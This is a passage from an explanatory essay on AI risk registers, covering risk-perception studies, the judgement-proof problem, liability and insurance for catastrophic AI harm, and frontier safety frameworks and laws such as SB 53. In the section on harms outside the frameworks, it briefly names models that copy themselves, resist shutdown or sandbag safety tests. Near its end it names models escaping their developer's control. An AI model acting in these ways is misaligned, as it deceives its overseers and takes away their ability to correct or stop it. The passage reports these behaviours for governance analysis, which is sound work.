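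Two things limit this result. Part of the correlation probably reflects real differences between the activities, since taking ecstasy, which was also on the list, is riskier and less beneficial than reading a book. And the test of whether risk ratings were the same compared averages over all 64 activities and allowed for a difference of up to half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a change in a few activities.

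The Swedish participants also learned nothing new about the benefits, whereas the American and British participants read a text praising the benefits. That may be why risk ratings changed in one study but not the other. If so, the effect of pairing would depend on what the opportunity entries contain. Staff would learn nothing new from an entry like "Customers become more productive", but a page of evidence on faster drug discovery might change how they see the attack.

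### Rare events that nobody has experienced

People can give a rare event too much weight or too little, depending on how they learn about it. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between losing 5 for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Both options have the same expected loss, but 83% chose the certain loss, as if the small chance were larger than it was.

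In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to choices of this kind. A person who is told that the probability of an outcome is p gives it the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is about 0.69 for losses. At 1 in 10,000, the weight is about 0.0017, so a director who read that figure in the register would treat the attack as though its chance were about 1 in 580. This stretches the formula a long way, because the experiment behind it used no probability below 1%. In their earlier article, Kahneman and Tversky had warned that people either exaggerate highly unlikely events or ignore them altogether.

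People who learn from experience tend to make the opposite mistake. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered participants a choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. They told some participants the odds. The others could press buttons to see sample outcomes as often as they liked before choosing. Of those who knew the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had sampled. A typical participant drew about 15 samples in total. Someone who draws seven or eight of those from the risky option has a little under a 50% chance of never seeing the loss.

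An AI company's staff have far less chance of seeing the attack. At 1 in 10,000 a year, someone who works there for ten years has a 99.9% chance of never seeing one, while fraud happens in most years. Staff who judge likelihood by experience will probably score the attack too low or leave it out. The directors, who only read the register, might overreact if they saw "a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic-scale attack", but they won't see that probability if staff have converted it to a likelihood score of 1 out of 5.

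The wording of the entry can also matter. Pighin and colleagues (2023) found that people were less willing to gamble when a chance of loss was written as "1 in X" than when the same chance was written with larger numbers, such as "10 in 10X". The effect disappeared when the expected values of the options were further apart. Heard and Rakow's *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks* reports experiments with 85 and 100 participants, who saw identical statistics about two scenarios and judged the more emotionally charged one to be riskier. A vivid account of a pandemic could therefore keep directors from overlooking the attack, but it might also make them as alarmed by a 1 in 1,000,000 chance as by a 1 in 10,000 chance.

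These experiments mostly used small gambles or simple scenarios. They are reasonable evidence that staff and directors could misjudge the attack in opposite directions, but they don't show which error would be larger in a company.

### How well people read risk matrices

Even when the estimates are good, people may misread the grid that displays them. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. The experiments used the likelihood bands from the UK's National Risk Register, the government's list of serious threats to the country. Each band covers chances about five times as high as the one below, and the lowest covers anything under 1 in 500 over the period assessed.

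Participants answered 18 questions comparing imaginary flood risks, such as which of two risks had its likelihood reduced more. In the first experiment, each participant saw one of four displays. Average scores were 7.6 for a standard matrix, 7.2 for a matrix with square cells, 7.75 for a "logarithmic" matrix, whose cells grew larger towards the corner for severe and likely risks, and 7.2 for a short text. Only the logarithmic matrix did significantly better than the text, by about half a question.

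The second experiment also varied the labels on the scales. Some people saw the usual 1 to 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which show that each band is five times the last. The researchers also compared explaining the bands in a separate key with explaining them in the display itself. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of 18.

| Display | Labels 1 to 5 | Labels 1 to 625 |
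|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix, separate key | 7.60 | 10.32 |
| Standard matrix, built-in explanation | 7.84 | 10.86 |
| Growing cells, separate key | 7.40 | 10.10 |
| Growing cells, built-in explanation | 8.36 | 11.05 |
| Text, separate key | 7.23 | 10.91 |
| Text, built-in explanation | 7.09 | 9.19 |

Changing the labels helped far more than changing the shape of the cells. It raised the overall average from 7.61 to 10.39, and most of the improvement remained when the researchers removed the questions that people could answer directly from the labels. With the better labels and a separate key, plain text did about as well as a matrix. Even in the best version, people got more than a third of the answers wrong.

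Better labels don't correct a badly designed scale. Suppose the AI company used the British likelihood bands and put the new labels on both axes, but kept its own five severity bands. Fraud would score 625 × 25 = 15,625, the privacy breach 125 × 25 = 3,125 and the attack 1 × 625 = 625. Directors would read these scores more accurately, but the scores would still be misleading because the severity ceiling at 625 keeps the attack in last place.

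Sutherland and colleagues didn't test colour, but a Winton Centre leaflet describes later research that did. People preferred reducing a risk if that would move it into a cell of a different colour on the risk matrix. This bias was strongest in highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use matrices. The researchers recommend avoiding colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. The leaflet doesn't include sample sizes or the strength of the bias.

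Such a bias would favour reducing the chance of fraud over reducing the chance of the attack. Halving the chance of fraud lowers its score from 15 to 12, which on many matrices would change its colour from red to amber. Halving the chance of the attack would do more good but leave its score at 5 and its colour unchanged.

Most participants in the two published experiments were new to risk matrices, and each saw only one or two risks at a time. Those who had used matrices before also did better with the new labels. The results show how people misread threats, but they don't show whether benefits distract people, because none of the displays included opportunities.

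### The trial that would settle the question

None of these experiments tested whether people respond differently to the same threats in a risk register when opportunities are listed alongside them. Efendic and colleagues came close without intending to. They had 192 British participants read about both risks and benefits, then excluded them because the combined text made it impossible to test the inverse relation. Comparing this group's risk ratings with those of people who read only about risks would be an easy first look at how adding benefits affects the ratings.

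A proper trial would recruit people who fill in registers for a living, ideally at AI developers. All of them would get the same evidence about the three threats in the example register. They would estimate the probability and cost of each, choose two entries to send to the board and divide a safety budget. The researchers would randomly assign them to one of four versions:

- a register with the three threats only
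- a register with the three threats and the two opportunities
- one register for the threats and another for the opportunities
- a register with the three threats and two minor extra ones

The last version is there because any longer list might draw attention away from the attack, even if the extra entries are not benefits. A second group of participants, acting as directors, would then receive the completed registers, some with a net total and some without, and decide whether to release the model.

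Staff should give their estimates in percentages and dollars as well as ratings. A reviewer quoted in Peer Community In's *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits* (2022) warned that comparing risk and benefit ratings directly is meaningless if people assign values to the two differently. The same objection applies to any register that treats a 5 for a threat as equal to a 5 for an opportunity.

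The trial would also need some threats whose true frequency the researchers know. If the opportunities lowered people's estimates, that alone wouldn't prove that pairing did harm, because the estimates might already have been too high. Participants should also be free to add their own threats, so that the researchers can see whether the opportunities prompt them to think of more threats.

The trial would need about 390 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two versions. Finding that many risk professionals would be difficult. For a difference of half a standard deviation, about 63 people per version would be enough, and a large company or professional body could realistically recruit that many.

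If people estimated the attack accurately with separate registers but underestimated it with a combined one, the combined register would be causing the error. If they underestimated it in both cases but not when they saw only threats, reading about the benefits would be enough to cause the error, and splitting the register wouldn't fix it.

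## Whose gains are set against whose losses

Even if staff estimate every entry accurately and nobody misreads the scores, adding up the register treats all the gains and losses as if they belonged to one person, whose gains could make up for the losses. In the example register, customers gain from higher productivity and patients from faster research, while a pandemic would kill many people who had never used the model. The company can't lose more than it is worth, however much damage it does.

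### What the owners can lose

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose their investment but victims can't pursue their other property. Suppose the company in the example is worth $500 billion. This is plausible, since Fortune (2026) gave OpenAI's latest valuation as $852 billion and Beinsure's *Anthropic IPO filing reveals $16.3 bn revenue* (2026) put Anthropic's planned listing at potentially $2 trillion. The attack would cost the world $10 trillion but the owners at most $500 billion. At a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected loss is $1 billion to the world and at most $50 million to the owners.

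The table adds up the register in three ways, on the assumption that the owners keep half of the expected gains as profit and would have to pay for all the fraud and the privacy breach.

| Whose gains and losses | Attack at 1 in 10,000 | Attack at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | +$1.8 billion | −$7.2 billion |
| The owners' | +$1.1 billion | +$0.65 billion |
| Everyone's gains, the owners' losses | +$2.75 billion | +$2.3 billion |

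If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the release is a very bad bet for the world but a good one for the owners. The owners' total stays positive until the chance reaches about 1 in 430, while the world's turns negative at 1 in 3,600.

A company could easily produce the bottom row by accident if its staff describe benefits as gains for society but harms as the company's own fines, lawsuits and lost customers. A developer that wants to count benefits to the world, as Anthropic says it does, also has to count harms to the world.

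Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, lists risks for investors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the list includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing treats such harms as possible costs to Anthropic and doesn't count the harm its products could do to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to inform investors, but that focus makes it a poor guide to whether a release is worthwhile. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document on risks to the public, and has compiled a register of 103 AI risks that identifies who bore the losses.

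### The judgement-proof problem

Lawyers call people or firms judgement-proof if they can't pay the full damages they owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. As a result, firms may take up activities that are too dangerous. For example, a utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Firms may also spend too little on safety once they have started.

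Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss. Society does best if the firm minimises

x + p(x)L

But if a firm cares only about its average result and its assets, y, are smaller than L, it will minimise x + p(x)y. In the earlier example, a $200 million safeguard halved the chance of the attack and saved the world $500 million on average. It would save the firm's owners only $25 million on average, so buying it would leave them $175 million worse off.

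The problem is smaller under negligence than under strict liability. Strict liability makes a firm pay whenever it causes harm, while negligence makes it pay only if it failed to take proper care. If the safeguard cost $40 million, the owners wouldn't buy it under strict liability, because it would still save them only $25 million. They would buy it under negligence, because it would save them the whole $50 million, provided the courts accepted it as proper care.

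Shavell's model leaves out conscience. Few people who run AI companies would be indifferent to a pandemic just because their company could lose at most $500 billion from it. But the model describes the financial pressure on them, and that pressure is stronger when competitors are less scrupulous.

### Insurance stops far below the catastrophe

Compulsory insurance is one of Shavell's remedies. If the company had to insure against the whole loss, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year, and its accounts would include the full expected cost of the attack. The company wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because 95% of the premium would pay for losses its owners would never bear.

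Shavell warns that insurance can also make firms less careful if insurers can't observe their precautions. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines a rule that only firms with enough assets may take part, which can exclude some firms that should be allowed in. A $10 trillion requirement would presumably exclude every AI developer.

Nobody sells $10 trillion of cover, and insurers have been withdrawing cover for much smaller AI risks. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25–50 million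 per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million. A fair premium for $300 million of cover against the attack would be $30,000 a year, and the policy would pay for 0.003% of the damage.

Insurers are allowed to exclude AI losses, but a man who helped write three standard exclusions said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Most AI lawsuits so far concern matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so the exclusions are weak evidence of how insurers judge the risk of a pandemic.

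The limits on insurance cover for AI developers are better evidence. CSIS explains that insurers rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent, whereas one flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic says in its prospectus that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance didn't fully cover even the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

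Nuclear power had a similar problem. Private insurers wouldn't cover it at a price utilities could pay, so Congress created a federal backstop through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance on the nuclear model, and CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for catastrophic AI losses. A backstop would help victims, but it would move much of the loss to taxpayers. The company would still have little financial reason to prevent the attack unless the government charged it for the coverage.

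### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. He wants courts to charge for this risk earlier, when a developer is sued over a smaller accident. The developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for having risked an uninsurable catastrophe.

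Suppose the model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of helping with a small attack that does $100 million of damage. Of the large attack's $10 trillion, $9.5 trillion would fall on people other than the owners, an expected loss of $950 million a year. To make the owners face that cost, a court would have to award

$950 million ÷ 0.01 = $95 billion

in punitive damages after a small attack. A company worth $500 billion could conceivably pay that.

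Weil also favours strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where the law makes people pay for injuries even if they were careful. By 2026 he had added insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk on the proposal.

This choice seems to conflict with Shavell's finding that negligence gives judgement-proof firms a stronger reason to take care, but that finding depends on courts knowing what proper care is, and even frontier AI developers often disagree about that. Strict liability also makes a firm pay for harm that occurs despite every reasonable precaution.

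Current American law would need to change. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his argument, says that the law requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. In the example, the punitive award would be 950 times the harm. In 2003 the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

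A court would also need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that hadn't happened. The award would be $4.75 trillion if the court believed the expert who put the large attack at 1 in 200, and $950 million if it believed the one who said 1 in a million. If small attacks were ten times rarer, the award based on the company's own estimate would be $950 billion, more than the company is worth. The remedy therefore works only if smaller accidents are reasonably common.

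Companies might respond by preventing the small accidents that get them sued without making a catastrophe much less likely. In the discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this could be a problem. He proposed basing punitive damages heavily on how much preventing that kind of accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. That is sensible, but the court would have to estimate that reduction too.

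Full liability could also discourage useful releases, because developers don't keep all the benefits they create. If the owners had to bear all $1.5 billion of expected harm in the example register, they would need to keep about 45% of the gains to break even. With a smaller share, they would abandon a release worth a net $1.8 billion to the world. This is a serious objection to relying on liability alone, although subsidies for useful research might help.

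Other legal scholars give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the core policy problem directly. But Shavell's analysis gives some support to combining liability with regulation, since regulators can require precautions whatever a firm is worth.

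### Could the winners compensate the losers?

Even if the company had to pay for all the harm it caused, somebody would still need to justify setting one person's gain against another's loss. Economists usually do so with a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A project passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay them.

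Fraud in the example register easily passes the test of whether those who gain could compensate those who lose. If customers gain $2 billion and fraud victims lose $500 million, the customers could repay the victims and keep $1.5 billion.

Whether the attack passes the test depends on when we apply it. Suppose the whole $10 trillion represents deaths valued at $10 million each, so the attack would kill a million people. If 8 billion people are equally exposed, each has a 1 in 80 million chance of dying in the attack in a given year. At $10 million per life, that risk is valued at 12.5 cents per person, so the winners could compensate everyone with a total of $1 billion out of expected gains of $3.3 billion.

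After an attack, the two gains would total at most $7 billion, and no amount of money can compensate the dead. John Broome argued in *Trying to value a life* (1978) that if planners knew whom a project would kill, no finite sum would be enough to compensate those people. In his view, not knowing their names is a poor reason to approve the project.

Defenders of the test reply that people accept tiny risks of death for tiny rewards all the time, for instance by crossing the road to a cheaper café. That seems right for a risk of 1 in 80 million. But unlike someone crossing the road, most people exposed to the attack would not have chosen the risk and would never receive their 12.5 cents.

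Hicks defended the compensation test by arguing that if society keeps choosing projects that pass it, nearly everyone should come out ahead in the long run, because the losers from one project will gain from others. This is plausible for roads and trade agreements, but it fails for anyone a project kills, and if a project causes extinction, there are no later projects to make up for the loss.

### Hansson on imposing risks

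In *Weighing risks and benefits* (2004), Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, distinguished two ways of weighing risks. One is to add up everyone's risks and compare the total with everyone's benefits, as the example register does. The other is to compare each person's risks with that person's benefits, as doctors normally do. They don't give a patient a dangerous drug just because the results will help other people more than the drug harms the patient, unless the patient has volunteered for research.

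Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be put in danger by others. A large total benefit isn't enough to cancel this right, so a company can't justify a risk to a farmer in Malawi merely by pointing to higher productivity in California.

If the right not to be exposed to risk had no exceptions, it would forbid almost everything. Driving to work puts pedestrians at risk, and so does delivering medicine to a hospital. In *Ethical criteria of risk acceptance* (2003), Hansson therefore allows exposing a person to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians can accept traffic because they also travel by bus, receive deliveries and may need an ambulance.

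In the example register, the result of this test depends on who gets the benefits. If the expected gains were spread evenly, they would come to about 41 cents per person, more than three times the 12.5 cents of risk from the attack. If they all went to 500 million customers, the other 7.5 billion people would bear 94% of the risk and get nothing. The net total would be +$1.8 billion in both cases. The company could improve the distribution by making new medicines cheap everywhere, but the total would stay the same.

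The weak point of Hansson's criterion is that it doesn't settle how widely to draw the system. A developer could say that its model belongs to a long history of technological progress, which has made nearly everyone better off, including people whom particular inventions harmed. On that view, almost any new technology would pass. If we judged each release alone, many useful ones would fail, because their benefits reach some people years later or not at all. The criterion still requires the developer to give a reason to the people who bear the risk, not just to those who gain.

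### Irreversible harm and the cost of waiting

The register also adds recoverable losses and permanent ones together. If the company delays the model for a year, customers miss a year of higher productivity but can have it the year after. If a release leads to human extinction, nobody can recover what is lost or learn from the mistake.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that this can make waiting worthwhile even when going ahead has a positive expected value. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the attack is impossible and a 1% chance that it is possible, with a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. The average annual chance is still 1 in 10,000, so the release is still worth $1.8 billion a year. A year of testing would show whether the attack is possible.

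| Choice | Approximate expected value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw the model | $18 billion |
| Test for a year, then release if it is safe | $25 billion |
| Release now and withdraw the model if the tests go badly | $27 billion |

Waiting is worth about $7 billion more than an irrevocable release, because a company that waits never releases a model that turns out to be dangerous, and so avoids all ten years of exposure. But if the company can withdraw the model, releasing it immediately is slightly better than waiting. The argument for delay is much stronger when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because nobody can recall the copies. It would also be stronger if the possible harm were extinction, which one bad year could cause before the tests were finished.

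Delaying the release would also lead to deaths. If the $5 billion gain from faster medical research came entirely from saving lives, valued at $10 million each, it would mean 500 people saved. The research has a 30% chance of success, so a year's delay would lead to 150 deaths on average. The attack kills 100 people a year on average, so on these figures the delay would do more harm than good. The deaths from delay are also irreversible, and the people who died would not have consented to the delay, just as the victims of an attack would not have consented to the release.

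The balance changes if the company uses the year to make the model safer. Suppose the work permanently halves the chance of the attack. The delay then causes a net loss of 50 lives in the first year but saves 50 in each later year, so the savings offset the loss by the end of the second year. If nobody improves the safeguards during the delay, it saves no lives in later years.

Bostrom uses the same reasoning on a much larger scale to argue for moving quickly. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and if superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, even a short delay would mean a very large number of preventable deaths. For those who die, death is as final as extinction would be, though his analysis leaves out future generations.

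Hansson's position might still favour waiting, because a company that releases a dangerous model creates a new danger, while one that delays a medicine leaves people with a danger they already face. Many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths will reject that distinction and favour whichever choice leads to fewer.

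## Company policies and laws that set limits on catastrophic risk

In the calculations so far, the decision to release a model depends on the sum of its gains and losses, in points, dollars or lives. Many large AI developers have published policies that treat the worst harms differently. Under these policies, a company names certain catastrophes in advance, tests whether a new model could help cause one, and holds the model back until its safeguards are good enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve such policies. The first common element is a capability threshold, the point at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards.

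In principle, a threshold policy rules out netting benefits against harms. The pandemic-scale attack in the example register would have its own test, and higher productivity couldn't make up for failing it. Whether this works in practice depends on which harms the company tests for and on the policy's exact wording about what happens when a model fails.

### From a named catastrophe to a decision

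Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which took effect in April 2026, has roughly six steps:

1. Meta names a catastrophic outcome. One is the spread of high-impact biological or chemical weapons to highly skilled groups.
2. Staff and outside experts work out how it could happen. In one scenario, a well-resourced group obtains a dangerous agent and scales up production. They then list the abilities a model would need to help, such as PhD-level knowledge of the relevant specialty.
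3. Testers measure those abilities, usually in a version of the model without safeguards. They give it tools and try to draw out its best performance, because a determined attacker would do the same.
4. Meta assigns a risk level. A model is "high" if deploying it could substantially contribute to any one scenario, and "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could. A model that would uniquely enable a scenario is also critical if Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned deployment.
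5. Engineers add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests.
6. Staff assess the residual risk. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards.

The tests for hacking ability show how the third and fourth steps work. Meta starts with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and gives the model ten tries at each. A model that succeeds on fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category is rated "moderate or lower" and needs no harder tests. Any other model is provisionally rated "high", and Meta won't deploy it until it has been tested on more realistic attacks. Taking over a simulated corporate network just once without setting off an alarm could confirm the "high" rating.

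Unlike the example register, this approach bases the decision on the worst scenario, so a good result on one test can't cancel a bad result on another. Staff also don't have to choose between the expert who puts the attack at 1 in 200 and the one who says 1 in a million. They measure what the model can do instead of estimating how often something that has never happened will occur. The drawback is that nobody can tell what probability of catastrophe the policy accepts.

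A threshold, like a band on a matrix, can also separate cases that are nearly the same. A model that solves 74% of the simple challenges avoids the harder tests that a model at 76% must take. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) tries to address this with "alert thresholds", which prompt a closer look before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The 2026 framework is version 3.1, the newest that Google DeepMind lists.

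### Harms that never reach the test

A catastrophe that isn't on the company's list has no threshold to cross. Meta includes an outcome only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- Plausible: someone can describe how it would happen, in a scenario that testers can simulate.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: nobody could bring it about now, at the same scale and cost and with the same kind of attacker, without general-purpose AI.
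- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has nearly the same list, which OpenAI says Meta's criteria partly inspired. It adds a fifth criterion, that the company can measure the relevant ability. It also defines a severe harm as one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

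The attack in the example register, which ranked last of five on the company's matrix, would probably pass both sets of criteria. It would be the only entry left, because fraud and the privacy breach fall far below OpenAI's floor and the two opportunities aren't harms. That result would achieve OpenAI's stated aim in choosing a high bar, which is to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size.

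The criteria work less well for catastrophes that happen gradually. Suppose that heavy reliance on the model slowly lowered the quality of medical care and caused a million deaths over 20 years. At $10 million per life, the loss is the same $10 trillion. A risk register would include the full loss if someone had thought of this harm. Under Meta's criteria, the harm might never qualify, because doctors could notice the decline and correct some of it. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable" and leaves them to other safety processes. Those processes may work well, but the framework's rules on holding back a model don't apply to these harms.

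Some gradual harms are hard to classify. Meta describes organisations that depend on AI until their staff lose the skill to check or overrule it. That would happen slowly but might be impossible to reverse, so it could arguably meet the fourth criterion. Meta lists it among emerging risks that need more research and have no thresholds yet.

Whether a danger counts as "net new" also depends on what it is compared with. In the first version of its framework, Meta (2025) asked whether an outcome was already possible with "existing tools and resources". Those presumably included AI models already on the market, so a danger could have stopped counting as new once one company released a model that created it. The 2026 version leaves general-purpose AI out of the comparison. OpenAI compares against the tools of 2021, which has much the same effect.

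Requiring a harm to be measurable can exclude the dangers that people understand least. These policies mostly lack the extra entry that Kaplan and Garrick wanted for whatever nobody has thought of. Meta's definition of "critical" is a partial exception, because it can cover new catastrophic risks "whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize". OpenAI has a second list, called Research Categories, for abilities that don't yet meet its criteria. These include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and "sandbagging", which means doing worse on a safety test than in real use.

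It is hard to set a threshold for a harm nobody can measure, and a policy that tried to cover every conceivable harm would become as crowded as a long risk register. But companies differ on which harms to include. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the criteria, while Google still has a threshold for harmful manipulation. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead rely on its terms of service, including limits on political campaigning, and on monitoring how people use its models.

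### Can benefits make up for a failed test?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives benefits no role in judging whether a model is safe enough. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, bases its judgement on the model's abilities, the harms they could lead to, the safeguards, and what other companies' models already make possible. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

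The framework still leaves room for discretion. OpenAI's leaders can reject the committee's advice, and the framework doesn't quantify "sufficiently". The company may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. This exception is based on marginal risk, the risk one developer adds to the risk others already impose, and doesn't depend on benefits. According to Fortune, OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk.

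In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal requirements. Under this policy, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. It judges residual risk by the scale and probability of harm, again without considering benefits. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

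Google's policy is the clearest exception. When a model reaches one of its misuse thresholds, Google requires two things before an external release. Safeguards must bring the residual risk to an acceptable level, and the model's weights must be secure enough against theft. Google can meet the second requirement in any of three ways:

- It applies the recommended level of security.
- It judges that the existing security is adequate, for example because it matches the security of similar models.
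- It judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

The third option brings back the comparison of benefits and risks that a threshold is supposed to avoid. In the example register, the benefits would outweigh the risks until the chance of the attack reached about 1 in 3,600. The option also applies only to open releases, which nobody can undo. The earlier comparison of waiting and releasing showed that a company has the most reason to be cautious in such cases.

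A reasonable explanation for the clause is that security measures keep weights from being stolen, which no longer matters once a company has published them. An open release could never meet a normal security standard, so Google needs some other way to decide. Google still requires the residual risk to be acceptable. That should be hard to achieve for a dangerous open model, because users can retrain it to remove its refusals. But Google considers other public models when it judges what is acceptable, and it has set no numerical limit.

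In its 2025 policy, Meta wrote that for any model below the critical risk level, it would "take into account both potential risks and benefits" when deciding how to develop and release it. The 2026 version drops that sentence. It allows Meta to deploy a high-risk or critical-risk model only if safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower", however useful the model is.

The new version also changes the action for a critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for a high one from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". These changes weaken the policy less than they appear to, because the 2025 version already let Meta resume work once it had found adequate safeguards. The criteria also cover more models now. Before, a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, which it couldn't do if a rival's model would serve an attacker just as well.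 Now it is usually enough that the model could "substantially contribute".

Meta has kept its section on benefits almost word for word, though it has shortened 2025's "tremendous potential for benefits" to "potential". In that section, Meta endorses considering benefits and risks together, partly because this steers it towards safeguards that don't also destroy the benefits. That is sensible, and it doesn't require subtracting the benefits from the risks. Suppose two safeguards would each make the attack unlikely enough, but one blocks every question about biology and the other blocks only dangerous ones. The company should choose the second, and it can do so without treating medical research as compensation for a pandemic.

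Some benefits belong in the risk assessment because they reduce the expected harm. A model that finds security flaws helps attackers break into systems, but it also helps defenders fix those flaws. If a model becomes capable enough, Meta promises to study whether attackers or defenders gain more and to consider giving defenders access first. Similarly, if the example model helped scientists make vaccines faster, the expected damage from a pandemic would fall, and the attack's entry should reflect that. Faster spreadsheet work would not change the entry, because it would not reduce that damage.

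The chip maker NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* is also on METR's list. It gives models numerical risk scores, and models with higher scores are supposed to get closer assessment and stronger safeguards. Like the band numbers on a risk matrix, these scores don't measure how likely a catastrophe is or how many people it would kill, though they sound more precise than "acceptable". A scale with a top score also limits how severe a harm can be rated. This matters more if the top score is added to other scores than if it triggers strict safeguards.

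### What the laws require

Legislators have begun to build on these policies. Their definitions of a catastrophe differ considerably from the companies' own, as the table shows.

| Policy or law | How large a harm must be |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident |
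| Meta | "Large scale, devastating", with no number |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property losses, from one incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
| EU AI Act | No number |

A biological attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic under SB 53, a California law, but would fall below the minimum in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's newer framework is much closer to SB 53, though its numerical threshold mentions only deaths, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries.

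SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. To qualify under the act, a harm must meet the numerical floor and result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The attack in the example register would qualify. Fraud wouldn't, even if it cost $5 billion a year, because it consists of many separate incidents directed by criminals.

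The law sets no limit on how much catastrophic risk developers may accept, and it has no rule on weighing benefits. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.06% of the $1.65 billion in expected gains that the owners in the earlier example would keep. A developer whose framework has a clause letting benefits outweigh risks can rely on it without breaking the law, so the companies' own wording matters a great deal.

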